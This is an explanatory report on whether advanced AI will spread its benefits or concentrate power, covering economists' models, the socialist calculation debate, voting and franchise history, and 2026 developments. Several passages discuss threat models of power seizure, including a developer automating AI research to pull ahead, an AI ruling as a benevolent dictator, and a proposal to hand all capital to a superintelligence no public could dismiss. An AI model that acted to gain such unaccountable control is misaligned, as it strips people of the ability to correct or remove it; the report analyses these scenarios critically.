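# Will Advanced AI Spread Its Benefits or Concentrate Power, and Can Its Development Still Be Controlled from the Top?

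## What is being claimed, and what would count as shared benefit or central control?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that can do much of the thinking employers now pay people to do. Economists, investors, company heads and political writers disagree about who will gain from these systems and who will govern them. Optimists expect cheap medicine, teaching and goods to reach nearly everyone, and some also expect societies to become more democratic or more socialist. Their opponents expect a small number of people to end up with most of the income, ownership and political power. People also disagree about whether any government can still decide which AI systems companies build, or whether the technology has already spread too far.

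### The optimistic argument

No single text seems to contain the whole optimistic argument. The version below is a reconstruction from several writers, most of whom accept only part of it:

1. People want better lives: more income, better health, more free time, more security.
2. They act on this wish through what they buy, how they vote and what they bargain for.
3. Companies and governments therefore put AI to the uses that buyers, voters and workers want.
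4. No government or other central authority can now stop AI from spreading.
5. So most people will share in the benefits.

A stronger version of the claim is that AI will also lead to democracy or socialism, either because voters will demand it or because AI by its nature makes such regimes more likely.

The closest to a complete statement of the claim is the 2024 essay *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?* by Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and early investor in the AI company OpenAI. He expects nearly free doctors and tutors for the whole world. He thinks ordinary people will get their share because capitalism exists "by permission of democracy" and because company heads must answer to customers, shareholders and public opinion. He calls treaties to restrain AI pointless, since nobody could verify them, and he thinks a monopoly is unlikely because small teams can now build with AI cheaply. He concludes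 that everyone will be better off, provided democracies pass the right laws, among them income redistribution, minimum living standards and perhaps a basic income for all. He repeated the condition in July 2026, when he amended Elon Musk's prediction that money will not matter in 2036. Fortune (2026) quoted him as writing that this would come true "only if the politics permits this great abundance."

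Other writers are more confident than he is in individual premises. The largest study of the wish itself is probably Anthropic's *What 81,000 people*. The company, which makes the AI system Claude, invited all its users to be interviewed about their hopes and worries, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. They all used Claude and chose to respond, so they don't represent people who avoid AI.

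Mark Zuckerberg makes the fullest case about purchases in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026). He promises every person a free basic AI agent and an auction for extra computing power, so that capacity goes to whatever people collectively value most. An auction, however, gives more weight to what the rich want, because they can bid more. He also argues that people will not hand sensitive tasks to an agent they distrust, which would force companies to build agents that serve the user (premise 3). In his essay *All Watched Over* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak makes the more general point that an economy is in the end about what humans value, but he also worries that concentrated power could be the "default path".

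Bargaining has weaker support. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) recommends that people bargain together over the information that AI companies need, but as a remedy for a concentration of power that it describes as likely if the industry stays on its present course.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) hold premise 4 most firmly, in *The future of AI is already written*. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. They argue that societies discover technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides, and that banning a technology with quick and overwhelming advantages only delays it. Drago's reply, *Technocalvinism*, rejects such total determinism. Zuckerberg does not accept premise 4 either. He treats the centralisation of AI as a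 real danger and credits American export controls on chips with slowing foreign developers.

Even if premise 4 is true, it gives little support to the conclusion. If nobody can stop AI from spreading, it will exist in many places, but we still don't know who will collect the income. Barnett and his co-founders promise abundance and longer lives without discussing who will receive them, and Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, complained that they give no evidence or argument for the good outcome. The premise may even count against a democratic result, since voters who cannot stop a technology have less control over it. An optimist can answer that voters don't need to control what companies invent, as long as they control who owns it and how employers, hospitals and police forces use it.

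### The opposing argument

The pessimistic case is easier to find in one place. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, from an organisation that advises people on careers, contains nearly the whole chain:

1. AI can replace human labour in many kinds of work at once.
2. Workers then receive less of what the economy produces, and owners of capital receive more.
3. A few organisations hold the best AI systems, and can use them to carry out large projects without needing the consent of a large workforce.
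4. Citizens lose their leverage, meaning what they can withhold from rulers and owners: labour, taxes, votes and obedience.
5. So power concentrates, and those who have lost it cannot win it back.

The third step, perhaps the least familiar, is that AI workers would remove the need to persuade large numbers of people that a project is worth doing, or at least tolerable. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. In the fourth step, a government that draws most of its revenue from AI companies no longer profits from having healthy and productive citizens, and strikes are ineffective because machines do the work.

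80,000 Hours says this outcome is far from guaranteed. AI may turn out less capable than its makers hope, rival developers may keep pace with one another, and ordinary regulation may redistribute the gains. Even the date of the first step is very uncertain. In a survey that 80,000 Hours cites, leading AI researchers estimated a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but a 50% chance that all occupations would be automated by 2116.

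Khosla accepts much of the pessimists' case. He expects AI to do 80% of the work in 80% of jobs and labour to lose value relative to capital. (Zuckerberg disagrees with both sides and predicts more employment over time.) Khosla and 80,000 Hours disagree about whether purchases, votes and bargaining will still give people influence once employers no longer need most people's work. In that case, people without wages would have little to spend and little to bargain with, so the optimistic argument rests almost entirely on votes and on officials continuing to obey them.

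### Who receives the income, who owns the systems, who decides

Much of the debate treats the distribution of AI's benefits and the concentration of power as one question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected the judgements of 272 experts, used a single category for "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". The word "democratization" also blurs the two. According to *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026), people who speak of democratizing AI usually mean that many people can use it, while its owner keeps control and leases it out. The central argument of a reply to Zuckerberg in Tech Policy Press is that billions of people could each have a personal agent, but all the agents would still run on infrastructure that a handful of companies control.

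Some writers deliberately combine the questions of who benefits from AI and who controls it. Jacobin's *Humanity Needs Democratic Control of AI* (2025) reviews a book by the economist Maximilian Kasy, who holds that whoever controls data, computing infrastructure, expertise and energy will decide whom AI serves. He may be right, but this is a causal claim, and testing it requires first treating the two questions separately.

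A state could own every data centre on its territory and pay each resident a comfortable income from the proceeds, yet hold no elections and leave residents no way to challenge its decisions. 80,000 Hours considers this kind of future possible, with people living better than the richest do today "if the powerful chose to allow it". The powerful could also change their minds. In Barak's version, the ruler is the AI itself, a benevolent dictator that looks after people as a parent looks after children. Conversely, a country could have free elections while a few shareholders own all the AI and voters have not yet taxed them.

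The following terms keep such cases apart.

- Shared benefit: most people's real income, services and security rise with AI, whoever owns it.
- Redistribution: the state takes part of the income of private owners and gives it to others. The owners keep the systems.
- Socialist outcome: the public owns or controls the main AI assets, such as data centres and leading models.
- Democratic outcome: the people whom AI affects can change, through votes and law, who controls it and how others use it.
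- Power concentration: a growing share of the ability to decide for others passes to a few people, firms or states.

The imaginary state delivers shared benefit but not a democratic outcome. Whether it is socialist depends on whether rulers whom nobody can remove can count as owning things on the public's behalf. Current Affairs' *The Only Ethical Model for AI is Socialism* defines socialism as "collective, democratic ownership", which the state does not meet. This stricter definition is better here, because a public with no control over the data centres owns them only in name.

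The American Bazaar (2025) reported that Khosla has also proposed that the American government take 10% of every public company and hold the shares in a national pool. This would be a public wealth fund, a state-owned portfolio whose returns go to citizens. The proposal is much closer to redistribution than to a socialist outcome, because the other owners would still control the companies.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes a scale of democratic outcomes that runs from minimal consultation to real collective control. A company that asks its users for opinions but can ignore them is at the bottom, below the threshold in the definition above. Meta's plan to let its board of directors approve the safety criteria for new models also falls below the threshold, because the affected public does not elect the board.

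Shared benefit is compatible with growing inequality. The labour share is the part of national income that people receive for their work; the rest goes to owners of capital and land. Suppose a country earns 100, of which workers receive 60. If AI doubles the country's income to 200 and workers receive 70, they are richer, but their share has fallen from 60% to 35%. The owners' income has risen from 40 to 130, giving them more than three times as much to spend on, among other things, political influence. In an April interview with Fortune (2026), Khosla predicted a dramatic tilt in the balance between labour and capital.

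### Control over what?

A modern AI system, or model, is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers set by training the model on data. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ operations in 2025, according to a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026 in Inside Privacy, a technology law blog. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to perform that many, and ten thousand such chips would need about four months.

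An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it, and nobody can recall it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated in its November update that such models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year. IISD, a policy institute, noted in its account of the report's 2026 edition that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace.

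Top-down control here means that a government, or several by agreement, can decide which AI systems developers build and can enforce that decision. It concerns new frontier models, which need thousands of specialised chips that few companies make or control. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Such figures are usually cited as evidence that power is concentrating, but they also mean that a government trying to restrain new models would have few companies to deal with.

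Control over existing copies depends on whether the model's weights are public. A company that keeps its weights private can switch a model off for everybody, but whoever publishes the weights permanently gives up that ability. Governments can control use separately, however many copies exist. For example, a law can forbid employers to dismiss staff on a model's advice, or forbid the police to scan crowds with it. Enforcing such a law requires inspectors and courts, but not power over chips.

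People who think it is too late to control AI mean different things. Khosla's remark that the cat is out of the bag best describes models that have already been copied, and he argues against treaties because nobody can verify how others use AI. Neither point settles whether inspectors could count chips. Barnett and colleagues mean that humanity cannot forgo a powerful technology forever. They allow that governments may be able to delay it or regulate its use, and a delay of some years is much of what many advocates of control want.

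### Four possible worlds

Whether anyone can control the development of frontier models is a separate question from whether power spreads or concentrates, so four combinations of answers are possible.

| | Power spreads | Power concentrates |
|---|---|---|
| Top-down control is feasible | Elected governments decide which frontier models developers may build, and voters, courts and rival parties hold those governments to account. Most people share the income because the law requires it. | A government, or a council of officials and executives, permits a few AI projects and keeps the best systems for itself. Citizens may be safe and even well off, but they cannot remove the people in charge. |
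| Top-down control is not feasible | Many companies, groups and individuals run capable models, and nobody can stop them. Competition keeps prices low and prevents any one owner from dominating, while dangerous uses spread by the same route. | No government can halt or direct development, and one company or country pulls far ahead of the rest. Everyone else may still use AI, on terms that the leader sets. |

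The optimistic argument predicts the lower left. Its fourth premise, if true, rules out only the top row, so the choice between the two worlds in the bottom row depends entirely on premises 2 and 3. Barak, who thinks that legislators and institutions still have choices to make, hopes for something like the upper left. The upper right resembles a hypothetical scenario from 80,000 Hours, in which the American government, afraid of China, merges the country's AI projects under a secret council and one company takes three of the nine seats. 80,000 Hours also describes a route to the lower right, in which the first developer to automate AI research improves its systems faster than anyone can follow.

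Zuckerberg would object that the upper-left cell is unstable because restrictions on AI lead towards centralisation. Whether control itself concentrates power is a separate dispute. Neither column guarantees safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about both narrow and wide access to AI, and argues that the consequences depend on whether people can contest decisions and hold decision-makers accountable.

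## Does AI by its nature favour socialism, democracy or autocracy?

Several writers think AI by its nature favours one political system, but they disagree about which one. If any of them is right, voters and governments have less to decide than the four possible worlds suggest.

### Claims about AI's political tendency

The investor Peter Thiel made the best-known claim on this question at a public discussion at Stanford University in January 2018. "Crypto is libertarian and AI is communist," he said, according to Stanford News' *At Stanford, first Cardinal Conversation spotlights technology, politics* (2018). Crypto means cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin, which work without a central bank. By "communist" he seems to have meant centralised. In a fuller version quoted by CTOvision, he first said that crypto decentralises and AI centralises, then offered the political labels as a more ideological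 way of putting it. Mind Matters (2021) quoted his later reasons, which were that a computer can know more about you than you know about yourself, and that Communist China loves AI and dislikes crypto. Thiel is predicting that AI will concentrate power, but these remarks don't cover who will own the systems or receive the income, so a private monopoly would fit his description as well as a communist state would.

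In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018) treats democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing information. Democracies spread information and decisions among many people and institutions, while dictatorships gather them in one place. In the 20th century, nobody at the centre could process so much information fast enough, which he thinks is one reason the Soviet Union made worse decisions than the United States. AI could remove this handicap and even turn it into an advantage, because machine learning works better with more data. He expects that a government that forced all its citizens to hand over their DNA and medical records would pull far ahead in genetics. Brynjolfsson and Benzell (2018), in *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy*, had similarly argued a few months earlier that centralised information makes it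 easier to centralise decisions, and that inequality and corruption can follow.

Two of Harari's own examples weaken his case. In the first, the program AlphaZero taught itself chess in four hours without studying any human games. This suggests that the side with the most data does not always win, though few problems have rules as exact as those of chess. In the second, Israeli forces arrested a Palestinian labourer because software had mistranslated his "Good morning" as "Hurt them". The authorities had the data, but any of the man's friends would have understood it better. Harari thinks people can still prevent digital dictatorship, mainly by stopping too much data from collecting in too few hands.

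Feng Xiang, a law professor at Tsinghua University, welcomes the tendency that Harari fears. In *AI Will Spell The End Of Capitalism*, a 2018 newspaper article, he argued that AI can manage complex systems through constant feedback and so offers the first real alternative to market signals. He expected mass unemployment to drive demand for nationalising AI. But he also argued that AI in private hands leads to a dictatorship of oligarchs. By his own account, AI can therefore lead to either communism or oligarchy, depending on who owns it. He relies on a "strong and stable state" and describes no way for citizens to overrule it, so his preferred future does not meet this report's definition of a socialist outcome.

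The British writer Aaron Bastani bases his argument on abundance instead of planning. In his 2019 book *Fully Automated Luxury Communism*, he argues that technology will end scarcity and lead to a communist society with luxury for everyone. The review *Aaron Bastani, ‘Fully Automated Luxury Communism’* identifies the lack of a theory of power and class struggle as a possible weakness, and another review, *Give Us Fully Automated Luxury Communism*, calls the idea "a strong brew of technological determinism". Abundance would make it cheap to provide for everyone, but owners might still not share. Futurism, summarising an article by Bastani, wrote that people would also need "the right social structure".

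### The socialist calculation debate

Feng's claim that AI can replace market signals reopens a dispute that Ludwig von Mises began in 1920 with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*. Mises imagined a society in which the public owns all the means of production, such as factories, machines and raw materials. People could still trade consumer goods, so those would have prices, but machines and steel would not, because nobody would buy or sell them. Without those prices, planners deciding whether to dam a river for electricity or extend a coal mine could not tell which option used up less of what people value. A farmer living alone can make such judgments without prices, but Mises thought planners could not do so in an economy with thousands of factories, most of them making parts and materials for other factories.

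The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in the 1930s that planners could imitate a market. A central board would set prices for all inputs, and the managers of public enterprises would minimise their costs at those prices, while consumers remained free to choose what to buy. The board would raise the prices of inputs in shortage and lower the prices of those in surplus until supply matched demand.

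In a later essay, published posthumously in 1967, Lange wrote that his answer could now be much simpler because a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He regarded the market as an old and rather slow computing device, but he did not want to abolish it. He accepted that some problems might be too complex for any computer, and he expected planners to check their forecasts for consumer goods against actual sales. He thought computers would be most useful for planning long-term investment, because current prices are a poor guide to conditions that the investment itself will change.

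Friedrich Hayek had meanwhile moved the argument away from arithmetic. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he pointed out that the facts a planner needs exist only as scattered, often contradictory pieces in many people's heads. A shipper knows of a half-empty steamer, and a factory manager knows of an idle machine. Statistics cannot capture such knowledge, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place and quality. Prices let people act on it without reporting it to anyone. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and thousands of users use less of it, though hardly any know why the price rose.

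Many economists after the war believed that Lange had won the debate. Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, contrast this standard account with a later one, chiefly by Don Lavoie. Lavoie argued that Lange had solved a static problem, in which tastes and techniques stay the same, while Mises and Hayek were concerned with an economy in which both keep changing. He thought the difficulty was that nobody could write down the planners' equations in the first place. Cottrell and Cockshott reject both accounts. They agree that Lange's system is a poor model of a real socialist economy, but they argue that planners could calculate in hours of labour instead of money, and that Western computers of 1993 were already fast enough to do the calculations.

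### A plan for two goods

An imaginary economy that makes only steel and electricity shows what such a calculation involves. Each industry needs the other's product.

| Input | For 1 unit of steel | For 1 unit of electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Electricity | 0.5 | 0 |
| Hours of labour | 7 | 1 |

Households want 20 units of steel and 100 of electricity. If the planners simply ordered these amounts, the two industries would use up 14 units of steel and 10 of electricity themselves, leaving households only 6 and 90. Total output must cover both uses. Writing *S* for steel and *E* for electricity:

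*S* = 0.2*S* + 0.1*E* + 20

*E* = 0.5*S* + 100

The solution is *S* = 40 and *E* = 120. The same equations can be written for any number of goods as *x* = *Ax* + *d*, where *x* lists total outputs, *A* is the table of inputs and *d* lists what households want. A computer can solve them by repeated addition. It starts with what households want (20 and 100), adds the inputs needed to make those goods (14 and 10), then the inputs needed to make those inputs (3.8 and 7), and continues until the additions are negligible and the totals are close to 40 and 120.

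The planners can also work out how much labour each good requires, including the labour in its inputs. A unit of steel takes 10 hours: 7 hours directly, 2 for the steel it uses and 1 for the electricity. A unit of electricity takes 2 hours. Suppose a new furnace needs one more unit of electricity for each unit of steel but saves 3 hours of work. The extra electricity takes only 2 hours to produce, so the furnace is worth having. The planners can therefore make the sort of comparison that Mises thought impossible without market prices.

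Mises had already objected that counting in hours treats simple and highly skilled work as equal and ignores scarce raw materials. If the new furnace also used a rare metal, the calculation above could give the wrong answer.

### What faster computers solve, and what they don't

Planning a real economy is a much bigger problem. The economist Yuri Maltsev wrote in a foreword to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay that the Soviet government set 22 million prices and more than 90 million work quotas. He also recalled a joke by the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko, who said that a complete and consistent plan for the next year, prepared with the help of computers, would be ready in 30,000 years.

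Computers are now fast enough to make the joke largely out of date, at least for equations like those above. Suppose an economy has ten million products and each needs 100 direct inputs. One round of additions takes about two billion operations, and 100 rounds take 200 billion. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second could in principle finish in a small fraction of a second. Real planners would also have to choose among production methods, respect the capacity of each factory and schedule everything over time, which is considerably harder, but the number of equations alone is no longer a strong argument against planning.

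The remaining objections concern the numbers that go into the equations. Somebody has to know that a unit of steel takes 0.2 units of steel to make, and the figure differs between mills and changes when a furnace wears out. A faster chip doesn't solve this problem, which Hayek raised, because the foreman may know the figure without having written it down.

The foreman's manager may also have a reason to lie. Suppose he tells the planners that he needs 0.3 units of steel for each unit he makes, to have some to spare. The computer then sets steel output at about 46 units instead of 40 and allots the mill 14, although it needs only 9. The plan is wasteful even though the calculation is correct. According to Maltsev, Soviet planners made such behaviour profitable by setting an enterprise's planned profit as a percentage of its costs, so it earned more by spending more. Hayek expected Lange's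 system to need a huge bureaucracy to check on managers. AI could do some of the checking by comparing reports with meter readings and deliveries, but the checkers and their superiors also have interests of their own.

Finally, somebody has to decide that households should get 20 units of steel and 100 of electricity, because the equations take these figures as given. The figures could come from what people buy, from a vote or from a dictator who wants tanks, and the computer would work equally well. Cottrell and Cockshott want consumers' choices to guide the plan, and they ask of any claim to maximise usefulness, "Useful effect for whom, as defined by whom?" In a market, people with more money have more influence over what counts as useful.

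### Does AI move decisions to headquarters?

Modern AI differs from Lange's computer because it may also help to gather the missing knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that it weakens Hayek's objection in two ways. It turns know-how that people could not previously put into words into data that a company can copy and send, for instance by learning from recordings of experts at work. It also lets one decision-maker take in far more information at once. (Hitzig has a connection with the industry: Hitzig and Brynjolfsson's conference slides list OpenAI as one of her affiliations.)

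Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. A manager who owns her café has a stronger reason to study her customers, since she keeps something even if she falls out with the chain. Central ownership, on the other hand, lets headquarters coordinate the cafés. Let λ be the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of extra effort, and α the share of that value a manager could achieve without headquarters. As long as only the manager can hold the local knowledge, it is better for her to own the café, which is Hayek's conclusion. Once the knowledge can move, central ownership is certain to be better if

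λ > 1 + 3α.

If α is 0.2, coordination has to raise the value of effort by more than 60%. In a larger version of the model, headquarters can coordinate only as many cafés as it can understand. For a chain of 100 cafés with the same α, λ must exceed about 4.8 if headquarters can understand 25 of them, but only about 1.2 if it can understand all 100. AI makes centralisation worthwhile in more cases by increasing the number of cafés headquarters can understand.

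The early evidence for central planning by computer comes mostly from older technology. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples, and a founder said managers were there to carry out the plan, not to make it. This is a good example of planning inside a company, but the company still had to sell its cookies to people who could buy something else, so the case gives little support to planning a whole economy.

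Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, thinks the knowledge could just as well flow the other way. He points out in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that much of a franchise's unwritten knowledge, about marketing and supply chains for example, sits at headquarters. AI could give it to the café owner, who might then no longer need the franchise. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it. He also questions drawing conclusions about socialism from a model of firms. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow outwards, but they expect the centre to keep its advantage wherever one unit's decisions strongly affect another's. They also expect some decisions to stay local, because rare situations leave little data to learn from, distant machines cannot wait for instructions, and laws may require a human to decide.

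The disagreement is partly about how closely businesses depend on one another, and partly about who can get good models. Goldfarb's case requires wide access, and he expects competition and open models to provide it. The economist Daron Acemoglu is less sure. In a 2023 column in Khaleej Times, he doubted that even an all-powerful language model could cope with Hayek's dispersed knowledge, but he also doubted that markets would keep information decentralised when the companies leading AI are in the business of centralising it. A reader commenting on the Cosmos Institute's blog noted that neither a human body nor an ant colony has a central planner, and argued that society could likewise become much more centralised without one.

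### Can abundance make inefficiency harmless?

A more radical argument for socialism does not depend on planning being efficient. Under this proposal, the state would take long-term control of capital from all private owners just before anyone builds artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human. The state would then hand that control to the ASI, under a constitution that requires equal distribution. Even if this economy were only 1% as efficient as a capitalist one with the same technology, the argument goes, it could still give everyone a very good living. The state would have to act before ASI is built because the owners may be too powerful to dispossess afterwards.

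The argument depends on how much richer ASI would make the world. If a capitalist economy with ASI produced 1,000 times today's output, 1% of that would still be ten times today's output. If it produced only 20 times as much, 1% would be a fifth of today's output, and most people would probably be poorer than they are now.

One critic replied that no socialist has ever defended such a system, and that it amounts to enlightened despotism under a ruler whom nobody can challenge. The proposer admitted using "socialism" loosely, but asked whether the alternative was any less authoritarian if people who had made or inherited money before ASI arrived went on to control politics. That is a fair complaint about oligarchy, but the proposal still isn't democratic, because the public would have no control over an ASI that it couldn't dismiss and whose constitution it couldn't amend. The critic also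 doubted that more information would settle disputes about distribution, since people disagree about what is fair even when they agree on the facts. Enormous wealth might answer Mises's objection, but somebody would still have to choose the goals.

### Mainframes and personal computers

In *All Watched Over*, Boaz Barak uses the history of computing to argue that AI has no fixed political tendency. In the 1960s, computers were large, expensive machines from companies such as IBM, and many people on the left hated them as part of the military-industrial complex. A group of Californian hobbyists saw that computers could liberate people if they became small and cheap. Their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer.

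So far AI has moved towards centralisation. According to scaling laws, a model's performance improves with the computing power and data that go into it, which favours ever larger data centres. Barak accepts these laws but denies that they determine who will hold power. He thinks legislators, institutions and the public can still decide how much efficiency or safety to give up for individual freedom. He wants nobody, including AI itself, to have a monopoly on intelligence, and he doubts that centralised development can lead to a decentralised future.

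The comparison with personal computers is imperfect, because a hobbyist could buy an Apple II but can't buy a frontier data centre. But a finished model needs far less hardware to run than to train, and open-weight models have not been far behind the leading closed ones. Small machines don't guarantee freedom, though. Harari notes that people once expected the internet to free them from all centralised systems, and he thinks it now threatens to make central authority stronger than ever.

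AI makes it easier for a centre to collect information, coordinate many units and watch people. It also makes it easier for one person to do work that used to need a department. Which effect is stronger will probably vary between industries, and even a very strong centralising effect would not determine who owns the centre. Jacobin's *Democratize AI or Make the AI Oligarchy an Inevitability*, written from a socialist perspective, agrees that the result "depends on who owns the robots". But ownership alone does not determine the result, since Feng's state would own them too. A ministry, a supermarket chain and an elected city council could all run the same planning software, but only the council would have to stand for election.

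## How could people's wish for a better life shape the use of AI, and has it?

According to the optimistic argument, people who want a better life can influence AI through what they buy, how they vote and how they bargain. Purchases may bring them cheaper goods and services, but votes, strikes and the fear of revolution have had more influence on who gets the income from new machines. Economists have modelled how each works.

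### Voting for a share

Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard set out the standard model of voting on redistribution in *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (1981). In a simple version, the state taxes all incomes at the same rate, *t*, and pays out the revenue in equal amounts to everyone. Taxes also cause waste, because people work less or hide income when rates are high. Suppose the waste is *t*²/2 of average income, so that a 20% tax wastes 2% of income and a 60% tax wastes 18%. A voter with income *m*, in a country where the average is *a*, then ends up with

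(1 − *t*)*m* + (*t* − *t*²/2)*a*.

If the rate rises by one percentage point, she loses 1% of her own income and gains (1 − *t*)% of the average income. She wants the rate to rise until the loss equals the gain, which happens at

*t* = 1 − *m*/*a*.

People with above-average incomes want no redistribution. If everyone votes on this question alone, the voter with the median income decides the outcome, because a majority would choose her preferred rate of redistribution over any higher or lower one. Median income is normally below the average, since a few very high incomes pull the average up.

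| | Average income | Median income | Median ÷ average | Rate the median voter wants | Her income after tax and transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 80 | 0.8 | 20% | 82 |
| After AI | 200 | 80 | 0.4 | 60% | 116 |

In the second row, AI has doubled the average income, but all of the gain has gone to people at the top. If the tax rate stayed at 20%, the median voter would still end up with 100, because her equal share of the revenue has grown. With the 60% rate she votes for, she gets 116. If AI took away all her market income, she would want a rate of 100%, which raises the most revenue in this model even though it wastes half of all income.

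This is the purest form of the optimistic argument, in which the majority votes to take back more income as AI concentrates it, and nobody needs to plan or own anything.

### Why democracies redistribute less

The model's record is mixed. Branko Milanovic tested it on 24 democracies in *The Median-Voter Hypothesis, Income Inequality, and Income Redistribution* (2000). He found that countries with more unequal incomes before tax redistributed more to the poor, but the evidence that the median voter was the reason was much weaker. The United States did the opposite in the 1980s, when Congress cut the top rate of federal income tax from 70% to 28% as inequality rose. Across countries and centuries, redistribution has often been smallest where the poor seemed to need it most, a pattern the economic historian Peter Lindert calls the Robin Hood paradox.

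One reason is that the median voter is richer than the median resident, because poorer people vote less often and many immigrants cannot vote. In the model, if the deciding voter earns 90 instead of 80, the preferred rate falls from 20% to 10%.

Vladimir Gimpelson and Daniel Treisman also showed in *Misperceiving Inequality* (2018) that people in many countries have little idea how unequal incomes are or how their own compares, and that demand for redistribution follows perceived inequality more closely than actual inequality. Some voters hope to become rich, and others choose a party for its views on religion, race or immigration. Alberto Alesina and Edward Glaeser, in *Fighting Poverty in the US and Europe* (2004), attributed about half the gap between American and European welfare spending to America's greater ethnic diversity, and most of the rest to its political institutions.

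Money may matter as well. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 proposed policy changes and found that the average citizen's views had almost no effect on government policy after accounting for what affluent citizens and organised interest groups wanted. *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), by Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, found that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of those proposals, and that the rich won only slightly more than half of the disputes. Average citizens therefore often get what they want, but it is hard to tell whether their opinions are the cause. If AI made the interests of rich and middle-income people diverge, they could disagree far more often.

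### Why elites gave people the vote

The Meltzer-Richard model assumes that people can already vote. But rich men controlled most European parliaments until well into the 19th century, and then gave the vote to poorer people who were likely to tax them. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson proposed an explanation in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). In their account, a ruling elite that fears a revolution can use force, promise concessions or share power. Force is expensive, and promises aren't believable because the elite can break them once the threat has passed.

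Suppose the state can transfer at most 20 a year to each poor person, and a revolution would be worth 10 a year to them. A permanent transfer of 20 would prevent a revolution. But if the poor can threaten one only about one year in ten, the elite will pay only in those years. The transfers then average 2 a year, so the poor do better to revolt while they can. Giving them the vote solves this problem because they can also set taxes in the years when they can't threaten a revolution.

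British history gives this account some support. The prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament in 1831 that he wanted reform in order to prevent revolution. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that constituencies close to the farm labourers' riots of 1830 and 1831 were more likely to elect politicians who favoured reform. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico offer a more peaceful explanation in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004). They argue that politicians won small electorates by doing favours for a few people, and that part of the elite preferred a large electorate because it would push politicians towards public goods such as clean water. The elite may have had both motives.

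If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, people have good reason to distrust any promise by the owners of AI to share the gains later. The owners will have less reason to keep such a promise if machines can replace strikers and soldiers.

### Britain's long wait

Industrial Britain is the best-known case of ordinary people eventually sharing in the gains from labour-saving machines, though it took a very long time. The economic historian Robert Allen measured the delay in *Engels' Pause* (2009), named after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of Manchester's workers in the 1840s.

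| Period | Output per worker | Real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

In the first 60 years, wages fell by almost a quarter relative to output per worker. In the next 60 years, they made up more than half of that loss. Some historians, including Gregory Clark, date the start of the rise in wages earlier than Allen does, but few dispute that most workers gained little in the first decades.

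Allen explains the recovery mostly in economic terms. The new machines at first made capital scarce and profits high, and owners invested the profits until there was enough capital for wages to grow along with productivity. The dates support him on how the recovery began, because votes and unions came too late to have started the rise in wages, though they may have helped to sustain it. In 1842 Parliament rejected the Chartist movement's petition for votes for all men, which had more than three million signatures. Few working men could vote before the reforms of 1867 and 1884, and trade unions had no secure legal status until the 1870s.

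Acemoglu and Simon Johnson give politics a larger role in *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue that early factory machines mainly replaced skilled workers, while later technologies such as railways created many new kinds of work. Unions and reformers, they argue, then forced employers to share the proceeds. They say neither change was automatic. If they are right, whether technology replaces workers or creates new work for them matters as much as voting, and AI that only replaces workers could delay shared benefits indefinitely.

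The effect of votes is easier to see in public spending. According to Lindert's *Growing Public* (2004), British spending on social transfers such as poor relief, pensions and health care rose from below 1% of national income in 1880 to more than a tenth a century later. Parliament introduced old-age pensions in 1908 and national insurance in 1911, and the National Health Service opened in 1948. It also matters who gets the vote. The Reform Act of 1832 gave it to many middle-class men, and two years later Parliament made poor relief harsher and cheaper, much as the Meltzer-Richard model predicts for voters with above-average incomes.

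Some unions have already bargained over AI. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023, and their union, the Writers Guild of America, won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI. But the writers could stop production by refusing to work, and only about one in ten American employees belongs to a union.

### The American elections of November 2026

The American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the largest test so far of whether voters will act on their views about AI. Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from the Republicans. By 6 November they held 54 of the 100 Senate seats and 259 of the 435 House seats, according to Aronoff's *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (2026).

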